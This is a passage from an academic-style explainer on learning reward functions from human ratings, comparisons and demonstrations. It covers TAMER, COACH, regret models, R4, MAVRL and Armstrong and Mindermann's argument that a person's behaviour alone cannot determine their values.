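The zero point is harder to get from comparisons. Skalse and colleagues prove that Boltzmann-noisy comparisons of clips determine the reward of every possible transition, including its zero point, but their proof compares a one-step clip with an empty one. In practice, both clips usually have the same length. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) point out that, without discounting, adding a constant to the reward at each step then raises both returns equally and cancels out. In grid worlds that end at a goal, they found that this model of comparisons performed catastrophically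 unless they added a workaround for the missing constant. They suspect this is partly why researchers so often force every task to have a fixed length.

### What people report when they rate

All of this assumes that the learner knows what quantity the ratings measure. Researchers who train programs with human feedback have long disagreed about which quantity that is.

The obvious approach, treating feedback as reward and maximising its sum, can produce behaviour the trainer doesn't want. Suppose a trainer in the two rooms wants the program to go to R and stay there, so she gives 3 for walking into R, 1 for staying there and −0.5 for walking back. Walking back and forth forever has a return of about 13.4, while going to R and staying has a return of only 12. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier studies in which such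 cycles of positive reward produced unintended behaviour.

TAMER, which Knox and Stone introduced in 2009, avoids the cycles because it doesn't add up feedback. It learns to predict the trainer's feedback for each action and always takes the action with the highest prediction. MacGlashan and colleagues note that, because TAMER never looks ahead, this amounts to treating feedback as the return from taking an action and then acting optimally. If the trainer does mean her ratings this way, they determine each action's average reward. In the two rooms, she would rate staying in L at 8.1 and switching at 9. The learner would subtract the discounted value of the next room from each rating and get a reward of 0 for both actions.

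TAMER also assumes that the rating of an action doesn't depend on how the program has been behaving. MacGlashan and colleagues tested this by asking people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to train a virtual dog. The dog had to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones, and participants rated each of its steps on a slider from −50 to 50. For two episodes the dog behaved badly, acceptably or well, depending on the group. In the third episode every dog behaved acceptably, avoiding the green squares but taking a detour. Every dog took the same first step from the same place, but the ratings for that step averaged 9.8 if the dog had previously behaved badly, −18.3 if it had behaved acceptably and −10.8 if it had behaved well.

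The researchers concluded from this that feedback resembles an advantage measured against the learner's current behaviour rather than against the best action. Such an advantage can be positive. If a program always stays in whichever room it is in, switching out of L is an improvement worth 9. Once the program has learned to switch every time, the same action is no improvement and gets 0. Their algorithm, COACH, uses the feedback directly to set how far to push the program towards or away from what it just did. TAMER, by contrast, would rate the action lower as the praise faded, and MacGlashan and colleagues describe a robot task in which TAMER unlearned behaviour for this reason.

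The dog experiment is good evidence that ratings depend on past behaviour, but it fits the advantage formula less well. Under the formula, a dog that repeats its usual behaviour should get a rating of about zero. The acceptable dogs did repeat theirs, but they got the lowest average rating of the three groups, although their ratings did not differ significantly from those of the good dogs. Perhaps participants were annoyed that the dog had not improved.

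If the learner knows which behaviour the trainer is comparing against, these ratings still determine the reward up to the same transformations as ordinary advantages do, by a lemma of Skalse and colleagues. But the comparison shifts throughout training, and the trainer can only guess at the program's current policy from what she has seen of it. Later versions of COACH made little use of the size of the numbers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) restricted feedback to −1, 0 and 1, so the feedback set only the direction of each change to the policy. The method also required a guess at the trainer's reaction time, since a late rating would otherwise be attached to the wrong action.

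An algorithm that only has to find a good policy may not need to know what quantity the ratings measure. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) analyses three kinds of trainer. One reports immediate reward, another reports advantage over current behaviour, and the third gives 1 when the action matches the policy she has in mind and 0 otherwise. The paper proves that a modified version of COACH converges with all three, provided the trainer is consistent, whereas the original could settle on a worse policy because it ignored the discount factor. This doesn't help anyone who wants to recover the reward function, since the third trainer's ratings show only which actions she approves of. The paper also mentions behavioural evidence from 2019 that trainers, unfortunately, do not typically report immediate reward,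 the easiest kind of rating to interpret.

### Regret against partial return

Knox and colleagues raised a similar question about comparisons. Most work on learning from comparisons assumes that people prefer the clip with the higher partial return, which is the sum of rewards inside the clip. Suppose one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall it has not yet hit, and another shows a car swerving away from a wall and getting a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return because nothing bad has happened yet, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

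Their alternative is regret, which is the sum of the advantages in the clip with the sign reversed. In a deterministic world without discounting,

regret = V(start) − [sum of rewards in the clip + V(end)].

The swerving car ends in a much better position than it started, so it has low regret. A clip in which every action is the best one available has zero regret, and every other clip has more.

This property gives a short proof that comparisons based on regret identify the best policies. With unlimited comparisons of all possible clips, the clips that nothing beats are exactly those with zero regret. These clips show which actions are best in each state, and so which policies are best. The proof holds even if the person makes mistakes, as long as she prefers the clip with less regret more than half the time. Partial return fails when the comparisons are error-free, when episodes can differ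 in length, and when clips are a single step long and the discount factor is unknown.

The theorem guarantees recovery of the best policies, but not of the reward function. Regret consists of advantages, which shaping does not change, so a learner relying on regret can still end up pressing the broken switch forever. Noisy comparisons based on partial return do better here. Suppose the woman compares one step of staying in R with one step of switching out of L, with beta at 1. Under the true reward, she prefers staying about 73 percent of the time. Under the shaped reward, she would prefer switching about 98 percent of the time. Both clips have zero regret under either reward, so if she judges by regret, she picks each half of the time. Which model is better therefore depends on the use, though the learner doesn't get to choose how people judge.

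Knox and colleagues tested how people do judge by asking Mechanical Turk workers to compare clips of a delivery van in a grid. The van earned 50 for reaching its destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep, with small penalties for road surfaces and roadblocks. Participants first learned these rewards as sums of money and then drove the van themselves. After removing people who misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 participants. Regret predicted these preferences better than partial return did, with an average error (cross-entropy) of 0.57 compared with 0.62. Guessing gives 0.69. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, participants also favoured clips that ended in better positions.

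The difference is real but modest, and regret leaves most of the variation unexplained. Reward functions learned with the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often when the training sets were small, but those learned with either model always did when the sets were large. The study may have put the regret model at a disadvantage, since Knox and colleagues designed the task so that people would struggle to see the best action from most positions. Still, like the dog experiment, it suggests that people judge an action by where it leads as well as by its immediate reward.

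### Learning from the order of ratings

If the spacing of ratings is unreliable, a learner can ignore it. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, do this with a method called R4. A person watches clips one at a time and sorts them into classes such as bad, neutral and good. During training, R4 takes one clip from each class, predicts their returns and ranks them by those predictions. The loss is the average squared difference between each clip's predicted rank and its class number. If three clips belong to classes 1, 2 and 0 and the model ranks them 0, 2 and 1, the loss is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or about 0.67. Because ordinary ranks change abruptly when two returns swap places, R4 uses smoothed ranks that work with gradient-based training.

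An earlier method by White and colleagues, rating-based reinforcement learning, gives each class a fixed range of returns and pushes every clip's return towards the middle of its range. Kharyal and colleagues show that this can exclude the true reward function, for instance if the true returns of all the clips in a class are slightly above the middle. R4 never excludes it if the ratings are free of errors, the model can represent the true reward and the smoothed ranks are accurate enough. Kharyal and colleagues prove that, under these assumptions, the reward functions that minimise R4's loss are exactly those that give every clip in a higher class a higher return than every clip in a lower class.

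They call this set of solutions complete and minimal, meaning that the loss assumes nothing beyond the order and uses all the information in it. The set can still be large. A reward function that scores three outcomes 0, 6 and 10 and one that scores them 0, 36 and 100 both achieve a loss of zero, so R4 can't determine whether to take the gamble either. It also doesn't determine the order of clips within a class. According to the analysis, the loss fits each clip's average rating when ratings are noisy, so R4 should still recover the right order unless the noise is so lopsided that worse clips get higher ratings on average.

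In simulations with a fixed set of clips and ratings computed from the true returns, programs trained on R4's reward functions learned faster or reached higher final returns than those trained with White and colleagues' method on all three tasks. Other experiments, in which the ratings arrived during training, compared R4 with four rivals on six simulated robot tasks. R4 learned significantly faster than all four on three tasks and reached higher final returns on four tasks. Three of the rivals learn from pairwise comparisons, and the budget counted one rating as equal to one comparison, though a comparison requires watching two clips. The simulated raters fit R4's assumptions by construction, so the results show that the method uses order efficiently, but they don't show how people rate.

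The user study is more informative on that point, although it had only eight participants. They rated clips of a robot arm reaching for a target, a one-legged robot hopping, or both, and the researchers trained a separate reward function on each person's 100 ratings for each task. Participants chose their own scales and used between 4 and 12 classes. They could also add a class below their lowest one if they saw a worse clip, so the bottom of the scale was not a fixed zero. Many gave different ratings to clips with similar returns under the task's built-in reward. R4 handled this better than White and colleagues' method. On the hopping task, its average final return was about 1,410, compared with 724 for their method.

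Kharyal and colleagues take the small gap between human and simulated ratings as a sign that R4 is robust to human variability. That seems fair for these tasks, but the participants had read instructions that roughly ranked the behaviours, from falling over immediately to hopping repeatedly. The researchers also measured success by the built-in reward. If a participant rated a clip differently because she wanted something else from the robot, her rating would have counted as noise.

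## Comparing and combining demonstrations and ratings

We can compare two data sources by which reward functions each fails to distinguish. Skalse and colleagues call a source f no more ambiguous than a source g if any two reward functions that produce the same data from f also produce the same data from g. Then f is at least as informative as g. This condition holds exactly when someone with complete data from f could work out what the data from g would be. It is the earlier test for harmless ambiguity, with g in place of the reward function's use. The ranking is only a partial order, because two sources can each distinguish reward functions that the other can't.

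### When ratings beat demonstrations

Exact returns for every possible episode are at least as informative as demonstrations from a Boltzmann-rational person with a known beta. The returns determine the reward function except for potential shaping that is zero at the start states and the rewards of transitions that no episode reaches. Demonstrations don't determine these either, and they also can't rule out any other potential shaping or S′-redistribution. In the two rooms, shaping with Φ(L) = 5 and Φ(R) = 0 lowers the return of every episode by 5 but doesn't change what the woman does, so it can be detected only from the returns.

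This ranking requires exact numbers. Suppose the woman stands in front of a drinks machine with one button, which gives her tea or coffee with equal probability. She either presses it or walks away, and then the episode ends. The learner knows that walking away gives a reward of 0 and that beta is 1.

| Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | How often she presses | Order of the episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
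| 1 | 1 | 73% | tea and coffee tie, both above walking away |
| 3 | −1 | 73% | tea, walking away, coffee |
| 6 | −2 | 88% | tea, walking away, coffee |
| 1 | −3 | 27% | tea, walking away, coffee |

Demonstrations and ratings that give only the order of the three episodes can each separate some rows that the other can't. Demonstrations can't separate the top two rows, because her choice depends only on the average reward for pressing, but the ratings can. The ratings can't separate the last three rows, where the order is the same but her behaviour differs. They therefore don't show that she should press the button in the second and third rows but not in the fourth.

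The ratings help here only if she rates how the episode turned out. If she rates her decision to press, tea and coffee get the same rating, and the learner gets no information from the order that it couldn't get from her behaviour.

### What combining sources adds

Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two incomparable sources always leaves less ambiguity than either source alone. Each source reveals some changes to the reward function that the other does not, so a learner with both can detect changes it would miss with either one alone.

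The theorem doesn't guarantee a unique answer. If she presses the button 73 percent of the time, the rewards for tea and coffee add up to 2. If she also ranks tea above walking away and coffee below it, tea must be worth more than 2 and coffee less than 0. That rules out rewards of 1 for tea and 1 for coffee, but 3 and −1 still fit, as do 10 and −8.

Some pairs of sources narrow down the reward much further. Suppose a trainer rates each action by the return from taking it and acting optimally afterwards, as TAMER assumes, and the learner also has exact returns for whole episodes. Skalse and colleagues note that these two sources have complementary ambiguities, since the action ratings leave open S′-redistribution but no shaping, while the returns leave open some shaping but no S′-redistribution. A change to the reward that is consistent with both sources would have to be a shaping term that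 averages to zero for every action, so Φ in each state would equal gamma times the average Φ in the next state. In the state where Φ is largest in absolute value, this is possible only if Φ is zero there, and therefore everywhere. The two sources together thus determine the reward of every transition that an episode can reach.

Skalse and colleagues observe that most data sources seem to have similar ambiguities within a single environment. In the two rooms, Boltzmann-rational demonstrations and noisy comparisons of whole episodes rule out exactly the same reward functions. Even unlimited amounts of both would not rule out the shaped reward function that made the program press a broken switch forever. Exact returns for all episodes starting in L would not rule it out either, because that function has Φ(L) = 0.

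*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for rewards that are weighted sums of features, such as the colour of a floor tile. If every route through a building crosses the same carpet at the same step, no comparison between routes reveals whether the person likes carpet. Comparing routes in a second building with a way around the carpet would reveal it. The theorem covers any feedback that amounts to comparing episodes in one environment, no matter how much feedback there is.

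### How much each piece of feedback tells

In practice, learners have limited feedback, which can change the ranking. Larian and colleagues study demonstrations, comparisons, corrections (where a person improves on the program's episode) and emergency stops. They don't study ratings, but error-free comparisons of all pairs of episodes give the same full order as order-only ratings of those episodes would. Each piece of feedback rules out some of the possible feature weights, and the volume of the remaining weights measures the ambiguity.

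They prove that, with unlimited feedback, comparisons leave less ambiguity than any of the other three types. A perfect demonstration shows only that one episode is at least as good as the alternatives from the same start, whereas comparisons also rank the worse episodes among themselves. The proof treats a demonstration as the best possible episode, which makes sense if the outcome of every action is certain, as in their experiments. It doesn't carry over to the drinks machine, where the order of episodes is the same in the second and fourth rows of the table, but a perfect demonstrator would press the button in the second and walk away in the fourth.

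With five pieces of feedback of each type, demonstrations performed best, followed by comparisons, corrections and stops. One demonstration provides information about every action the person could have taken in every state she passed through, while each comparison gives a single inequality. Larian and colleagues repeated this with budgets from 1 to 20 in a small grid with two features. Comparisons came close to demonstrations at budgets of 15 or more but never did better. The paper sometimes describes this as a crossover, but its measurements show only that the gap narrows. Counting each demonstration as one query favours demonstrations if they take longer to give than comparisons.

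The choice of environment mattered a great deal. Larian and colleagues built a teaching program that is given the true reward, picks environments that expose different constraints, and then picks feedback within them. They generated 50 grid layouts and held out 10 for testing. Rewards taught this way led to optimal behaviour in the held-out layouts with every type of feedback, while randomly chosen feedback on the same budget did not. In another set of grids, which contained lava, random stops were more informative than random comparisons. The simulated stops mostly came just before a move into the lava, whereas two random episodes rarely differed in whether they touched it. A real learner can't use the true reward to choose its lessons, so the teaching program's results are closer to a best case.

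### Four kinds of feedback in simulation

*MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) trains one network to predict a reward, with a measure of uncertainty, from demonstrations, comparisons, ratings on a five-point scale and stop signals. Each kind of feedback has its own observation model. Training looks for rewards that make all the feedback likely at once, so the weight of ratings relative to demonstrations depends on the assumed noise levels and doesn't have to be set by hand.

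In a grid world, each kind of feedback left different things uncertain. Demonstrations gave confident reward estimates along the expert's path but little information about the rest of the grid. Comparisons gave information about more of the grid, but sometimes led to high reward estimates for places that episodes often pass through on the way to somewhere better. Ratings reliably identified the goal but not the rewards around it. Stops showed which areas to avoid but little else.

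Baur and colleagues then trained programs on the learned rewards in six simulated tasks. A score of 0 in the table matches random behaviour, and 100 matches a program trained on the true reward.

| Task | Comparisons | Demonstrations | Ratings | Stops | Demonstrations and ratings | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff grid | 59.2 | 80.4 | 41.1 | 84.1 | 99.7 | 100.0 |
| Sparse grid | 80.0 | 95.0 | 58.8 | 90.0 | 94.1 | 100.0 |
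| Trap grid | 78.3 | 46.5 | 60.4 | 46.1 | 82.0 | 95.3 |
| Acrobot | 74.4 | 99.7 | 99.2 | 99.5 | 98.9 | 97.9 |
| CartPole | 92.2 | 97.4 | 100.0 | 96.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| LunarLander | 47.5 | 115.7 | 56.6 | 69.3 | 105.6 | 93.5 |

The grids used 1 demonstration, 64 comparisons, 64 ratings and 256 stops. The other tasks used 4 to 32 demonstrations and 64 to 256 of each other type of feedback. Adding ratings to demonstrations helped a lot on the cliff and trap grids, but in LunarLander demonstrations alone did best.

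The combinations in this table also had more feedback in total. When Baur and colleagues gave every combination the same total (64 pieces, or 256 in LunarLander) and searched for the best split, using all four kinds scored only 61.9, 52.9 and 46.3 on the three grids. Comparisons alone beat that on the sparse and trap grids. Demonstrations with ratings did best on the cliff grid (99.1) and the sparse grid (88.2), but scored 55.5 on the trap grid, slightly below ratings alone. On the other tasks, combinations mostly matched the best single kind. These figures are noisy. Demonstrations alone scored 80.4 on the cliff grid with one demonstration but 45.4 when the budget allowed many more, and it is hard to see why extra demonstrations would do real harm. The results seem to give decent support for combining demonstrations with ratings, but only weak support for collecting every kind of feedback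 on a fixed budget.

A learner could also behave well without having found the true reward. Baur and colleagues measured how far the learned reward was from the true one using EPIC distance. This distance is 0 for reward functions that differ only by shaping, an added constant or positive scaling. It is about 0.71 for unrelated reward functions and 1 for opposites. On the cliff grid, the reward function learned from all four kinds of feedback produced a perfect score of 100.0, though its distance from the true reward was 0.48.

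An older way to combine feedback is to train a separate reward model on each kind and average their outputs. This scored only 54.9 on the cliff grid, which Baur and colleagues attribute to differences in scale and shaping between the models. Shaping can't be the whole explanation, since the average of two shaped versions of a reward function is another shaped version of it. A more likely cause is that each model has to extrapolate to cases its own data don't cover, and averaging gives those extrapolations as much weight as another model's estimates that are based on data.

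Learning from all four kinds of feedback also gave some protection against wrong noise assumptions. When the learner assumed the wrong noise level for comparisons, ratings or stops, the combined method kept at least 90 percent of its score on the cliff and sparse grids. When it treated nearly random demonstrations as nearly perfect, it kept only 38 percent on the cliff grid and 50 percent on the sparse grid. That makes sense if the assumed noise determines how much weight each kind of feedback gets, because demonstrations treated as nearly perfect can then outweigh all the rest. All the feedback was simulated, so these experiments don't show which of these mistakes is most likely with real people.

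### Choosing among the reward functions that fit

Many reward functions may still fit the data, and most methods pick one more or less arbitrarily. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *On the Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose picking the one with the smallest worst-case error for the intended use. A candidate's worst-case error is the largest error the learner could make by using it, given that the true reward could be any of those that fit the data.

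The best reward function for prediction may be one that the data have already ruled out. In one example, a driver who is late does 100 km/h on a road with a limit of 50. Either he always drives fast, or he speeds only when late, and we want to predict his speed on a day when he has plenty of time. Predicting 100 or 50 could be wrong by 50 km/h. A reward function that predicts 75 could be wrong by only 25, even though it is certainly not his. It is a sensible choice for predicting his speed but useless for learning what he values. Other uses of the same data may call for a different compromise.

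How much this compromise reduces the worst-case error depends on how we measure error. If the measure behaves like an ordinary distance, the compromise can at best halve the worst case, because any two reward functions that fit the data are each within the compromise's worst-case error of it, and so at most twice that error apart. If we instead measure the reward lost in planning, the compromise can eliminate the worst-case loss. Suppose the data fit both a reward function that is zero everywhere and one that gives reward only for staying in the right-hand room. A learner that picks the zero function might do anything, so it could miss all the reward if the other function is true. It loses nothing in either case if it picks the function that rewards staying in the room.

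Lazzati and Metelli tested their method on a simulated road with objects in different lanes, estimating how much better it is to keep steering left than right. Six pieces of feedback, a mix of demonstrations and comparisons, narrowed the difference in return to between −0.62 and 1.02. The method's estimate was the midpoint, 0.20, which halved the worst-case error from 1.64 to 0.82. The true difference was 0.39, so the estimate had the right sign, but the feedback was not enough to determine which direction was better because the range includes zero.

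A learner can also narrow the range by assuming more about where the data came from. For example, fewer reward functions fit if it assumes that a driver is optimal rather than nearly optimal, so the worst-case error it calculates can only shrink or stay the same. Lazzati and Metelli warn that this may replace an error the learner can calculate with one it can't, because the calculation is valid only if the true reward function is among those that fit.

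## Why demonstrations must be assumed good

Every result about demonstrations so far has relied on a known choice rule. But people procrastinate, forget things and misjudge odds, and nobody has a complete description of how they do it. Without a known choice rule, a learner must infer both the reward function and the planner that turns it into behaviour from the behaviour alone.

### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward function

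*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) represents a person's planner as a function p that takes a reward function R and returns a policy p(R). The planner therefore contains all of her skill, bias and confusion. The pair (p, R) is compatible with her behaviour if p(R) is the policy she follows, and finding such a pair is called decomposing her policy.

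Armstrong and Mindermann make the task as easy as they can by assuming that the learner already knows the environment and what the woman would do in every state, so watching her would teach it nothing more. For convenience, they also take policies to be deterministic, so for now the woman always switches out of L and always stays in R.

Their first result is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof is to choose the planner that returns this policy whatever reward function it receives. The woman may love the right-hand room, hate it, or care only about how often she opens the door, and this planner still has her walk to R and stay there. Any planner that produces her policy for at least one reward function is also compatible with her behaviour. So without a known choice rule, her behaviour rules out no reward functions,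 whereas a known rule left only potential shaping and a few similar changes undetermined.

Armstrong and Mindermann see this as an instance of Hume's argument that we can't derive what ought to be from what is without extra assumptions. They also explain that the probability of her behaviour given R is a sum over planners, each weighted by its prior probability, so it can't be calculated until someone supplies those priors.

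### The mirrored explanation

A planner that ignores the reward function is a strange description of a person, and it would be easy to dismiss the theorem for that reason. But there is a less contrived way to go wrong. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that treats each reward function as p would treat its opposite:

−p(R) = p(−R).

If we give this planner the reward function −R, the two minus signs cancel:

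−p(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R).

So if (p, R) fits someone's behaviour, (−p, −R) fits it equally well, which is called the sign symmetry. Under −R, the woman hates the right-hand room: she gets a reward of −1 for each step she stays there and 0 for everything else. The mirrored planner, −p, minimizes her return, so from the left-hand room it switches to the right-hand room at once and never leaves, for a return of −9.

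The mirrored planner responds to rewards in as much detail as the original does. If p is short-sighted, −p is short-sighted in pursuit of the opposite goal. If p makes bad mistakes less often than small ones, −p reproduces the same frequencies, so the 29 percent of visits on which the fallible woman stayed in L don't help either. (Ratings have the same symmetry, with a rater who gives high numbers to bad actions.)

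### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

Infinitely many curves pass through any set of points, and scientists choose among them by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann ask whether the same preference would solve the learner's problem. They measure the complexity of a planner and reward function together as the length of the shortest program that produces both, known as Kolmogorov complexity.

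Preferring simpler explanations barely helps rule out the mirrored pair (−p, −R). Adding two minus signs to a program for (p, R) turns it into a program for (−p, −R), so the two programs differ in length by a small constant, however complicated the person is. This preference also does little to rule out three other pairs, which Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate, because they are very simple themselves.

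| Pair | Planner | Reward function | What it implies about her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | Returns her policy whatever the reward | 0 everywhere | She wants nothing |
| Greedy | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does in each state, 0 for anything else | Everything she does is exactly what she wants |
| Anti-greedy | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does in each state, 0 for anything else | Everything she does is what she least wants |

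These three degenerate pairs are among the simplest compatible pairs. Given any compatible pair, a short program can compute her policy by applying the planner to the reward function, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. Each degenerate pair is a program for the policy with a short wrapper, so its complexity is within a constant of the minimum complexity.

The remaining premise is that the pair we would endorse, which sensibly describes what she wants and where she goes wrong, is much more complex. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture this and support it with examples. In an experiment by Ariely and colleagues, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A planner that models these people accurately has to include the size of the effect for each product, and perhaps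 for each person.

They also argue that a sensible decomposition needs information that her behaviour doesn't contain, because people disagree about what counts as rational. In one study, American and Indian participants explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another, people disagreed about which choices between particular gambles were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. Choosing one decomposition means taking a position on these disagreements, which makes the program longer.

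### How strong is the simplicity argument?

The length of a program depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that in a contrived language, the sensible pair could have the shortest program. Their results therefore apply only to "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as negating a reward function or picking the largest of several numbers take little code. Most ordinary languages seem to qualify, but there is no generally accepted definition of a reasonable language.

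Constant differences in program length matter too. A standard simplicity prior halves a hypothesis's probability for every extra bit of program, so a mirrored pair that is 10 bits longer starts out about a thousand times less likely, which would be enough for most practical purposes. But the 10 bits would come from using a language in which "maximise" is shorter to write than "minimise", and a language with the opposite convention would favour the mirrored pair. Choosing the first language therefore amounts to assuming that people are good at getting what they want.

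The conjecture seems to be the weakest premise. Armstrong and Mindermann can't prove it without defining a sensible decomposition, and they note that such a definition would probably solve the whole problem. The conjecture could also be false if the shortest program for human behaviour stores goals and plans for them, roughly as we imagine people do. The sensible pair would then be about as short as any pair can be, and the degenerate pairs would be slightly longer because of their wrappers. The argument about the sign doesn't depend on the conjecture, though, because the mirrored pair would still differ from the sensible one by two minus signs.

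Other definitions of simplicity don't obviously do better. Counting running time as well as length seems to penalise the greedy pair, because its planner has to run her policy once for every available action. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that if planners can read the reward function's source code, a slightly longer planner can recognise this special reward function and run the policy just once. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function also fails, because the greedy pair has a very simple planner and the indifferent pair has the simplest possible reward function.

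### Why watching her elsewhere doesn't help

Watching the woman with a broken switch distinguished the true reward from the shaped one only because the learner knew her choice rule. Without this knowledge, no such test can rule out the mirrored pair. The equation −p(−R) = p(R) holds separately in each environment, so the original and mirrored pairs predict the same behavior with a broken switch, a jammed door or anything else the learner could arrange.

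New environments can rule out some of the degenerate pairs if we require the reward function to stay the same. The greedy planner ignores what comes next, so it predicts the same action in L whether or not the switch works. If the woman changes her behaviour, that rules out the greedy planner's pair. But the pair fits her behaviour again if the description of each state includes which environment she is in. New environments don't rule out the indifferent planner at all, since it can return one policy for the old environment and another for the new one.

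Even knowing exactly how someone works may not be enough to determine what they want. The blog post *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* describes an agent whose entire program is to press one button until an outside observer presses a control, then press a second button until the observer presses the control again. The agent might want to press the first button and sometimes be forced to stop, like someone undergoing coercive brain surgery. It might want to press the second button and need the observer to free it from a constraint. Or the control might change which button it enjoys pressing. The agent would always behave the same way under all three interpretations.

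The problem also arises between two ordinary accounts of a person. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob with a full house, a hand that loses only if Bob holds two particular cards. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls, which ends the hand. She might want the money and be relying on the odds, which favour her. Or she might be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he holds the two cards. Her reward functions in the two cases are exact opposites in this hand, and she acts sensibly in both.

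Looking inside Alice's head might settle the matter, but as Armstrong and Mindermann note, only if we can tell which part of her brain represents the chance of winning. If her decision procedure estimates that chance from the cards and calls when it is above one half, she seems to want money. In real life we would probably watch how she plays when she knows Bob's hand. That would convince most people, but it relies on the same kind of assumption, that she is competent at getting what she wants when she knows the cards.

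### Does the sign mean anything?

One might object that the two mirrored accounts describe the same thing. A commenter on another blog post, *Practical consequences of impossibility of value learning*, describes a chess program that searches for the move with the highest score. If we negated all the scores, had the program search for the lowest one, and ran it on a machine that stores positive and negative numbers the other way round, exactly the same wires would carry current. The commenter concludes that the difference between rational and anti-rational exists only in our description of the machine.

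This seems right as long as we only want to predict the chess program. Both pairs lead to the same predictions, so by the earlier test the ambiguity is harmless. But confusing them does a lot of harm if somebody takes the reward function without the planner and has another agent maximise it. The sign of the reward function therefore matters for a learner meant to help, though not for one that only imitates. In the two rooms, a program that maximises the reward function R goes to room R and earns the woman 9. A program that maximises −R stays in room L forever and earns her 0, the worst result these rooms allow. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) makes the same point about an optimal demonstrator, whose negated reward function would give a learner an incentive for the worst possible behaviour.

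The commenter also suggests that misery is bad in itself and differs in kind from happiness, so the two states might be physically distinguishable. If so, we could find the reward's sign by studying the states themselves, but we would need evidence other than behaviour and an assumption about which physical states are bad.

### The same problem in welfare economics

Economists faced a version of this problem earlier, because they often infer what makes people better off from what people choose. Kőszegi and Rabin argued in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* (2007) that choices alone can never show which situations are better for someone, even with unlimited data and a perfectly rational chooser. They prove this in *Choices, situations, and happiness* (2008).

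The proof uses the fact that someone's happiness may depend on the options she had as well as on the one she picked. Adding the same amount to how happy each option on a menu would make her doesn't change her choice from that menu, because she compares its options only with each other. So any menu could be the one that makes her happiest, whatever she has been seen to choose. Letting her choose between menus doesn't help, because that choice is made from a larger menu. In the paper's extreme example, a woman would be happiest if an early, painful death were her only option, yet she picks cake over death whenever she can. A more realistic case is a person who always shares money when she can. She might enjoy being able to share, or she might share out of guilt and wish that the occasion had never come up.

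Kőszegi and Rabin reach a conclusion similar to Armstrong and Mindermann's, but from a different assumption. Kőszegi and Rabin assume that a person always picks the option on a menu that makes her happiest. This fixes the sign of the reward within each menu, but doesn't determine how the menus compare. Armstrong and Mindermann drop the assumption of rationality, and without it even a choice between cake and death reveals nothing about what the person prefers.

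Kőszegi and Rabin come closer to the planner problem when they discuss mistakes. They note that any theory in which people make mistakes has a rival in which people are fully rational but have odd tastes. Someone who bets on tails after three heads may believe that tails is due, or may simply like making that bet. The second account resembles the greedy pair, in which people want whatever they do. Kőszegi and Rabin prefer the first because it predicts what the bettor will do in new cases, while the second has to add a new taste each time.

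Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, avoid the question of what people really want. On their criterion, roughly, x is better for someone than y if she never chooses y when x is available. *Behavioral Welfare Economics* explains that this approach is appealing because it avoids potentially unverifiable assumptions about people's objectives and how these relate to their choices. But a mistake she makes every time then counts as better for her, and a mirrored woman's worst option would count as her best. The criterion still treats choices as good, but as part of its definition of welfare, whereas the learner would need a claim about the woman's mind.

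Another possibility is to ask people. Nielsen, in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, reports a laboratory experiment in which participants said which rules of consistent choice they wanted their decisions to follow. They then chose between lotteries and could reconsider choices that broke those rules. Many revised their choices to fit. This is good evidence that the original choices were mistakes if we trust people's considered judgments more than their first choices. For Armstrong and Mindermann, however, answers are just more behaviour, and a mirrored person's answers would be mirrored too.

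### What it takes to assume that someone is good

Armstrong and Mindermann call a premise that could break the tie a normative assumption. It is a belief about what people want, or what counts as roughly rational behaviour, that observation can't supply. People constantly make such assumptions about each other and often reach the same verdicts, so they must share many of them. *Practical consequences of impossibility of value learning* gives the example of clickbait, roughly something a person is likely to click on but wouldn't ultimately want to see. Programmers who label examples for a clickbait filter have to judge what readers really want. They can do this reasonably well because their assumptions are similar to the readers', but according to the post, the filter may fail where those assumptions differ.

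The strongest version of the assumption is that the demonstrator is optimal. This rules out −R whenever her choices affect her return, because someone who maximises her return can't also be minimising it. But it also makes the learner interpret every mistake as a preference. Shah and colleagues give the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. A learner that assumes he is optimal has to conclude that he wanted to lose sleep working towards a deadline he would miss.

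Assuming that the demonstrator is noisily optimal allows for some mistakes. Suppose she chooses between tea and coffee and picks tea 73 percent of the time. Under the Boltzmann rule, beta times the difference in reward (tea minus coffee) is then about 1. Beta could be 1 and the difference 1, or beta could be 0.5 and the difference 2. Beta could also be −1 and the difference −1, which would mean that she prefers coffee but usually picks tea. Her choices determine only the product, so assuming that beta is positive determines the sign of the difference but not its size.

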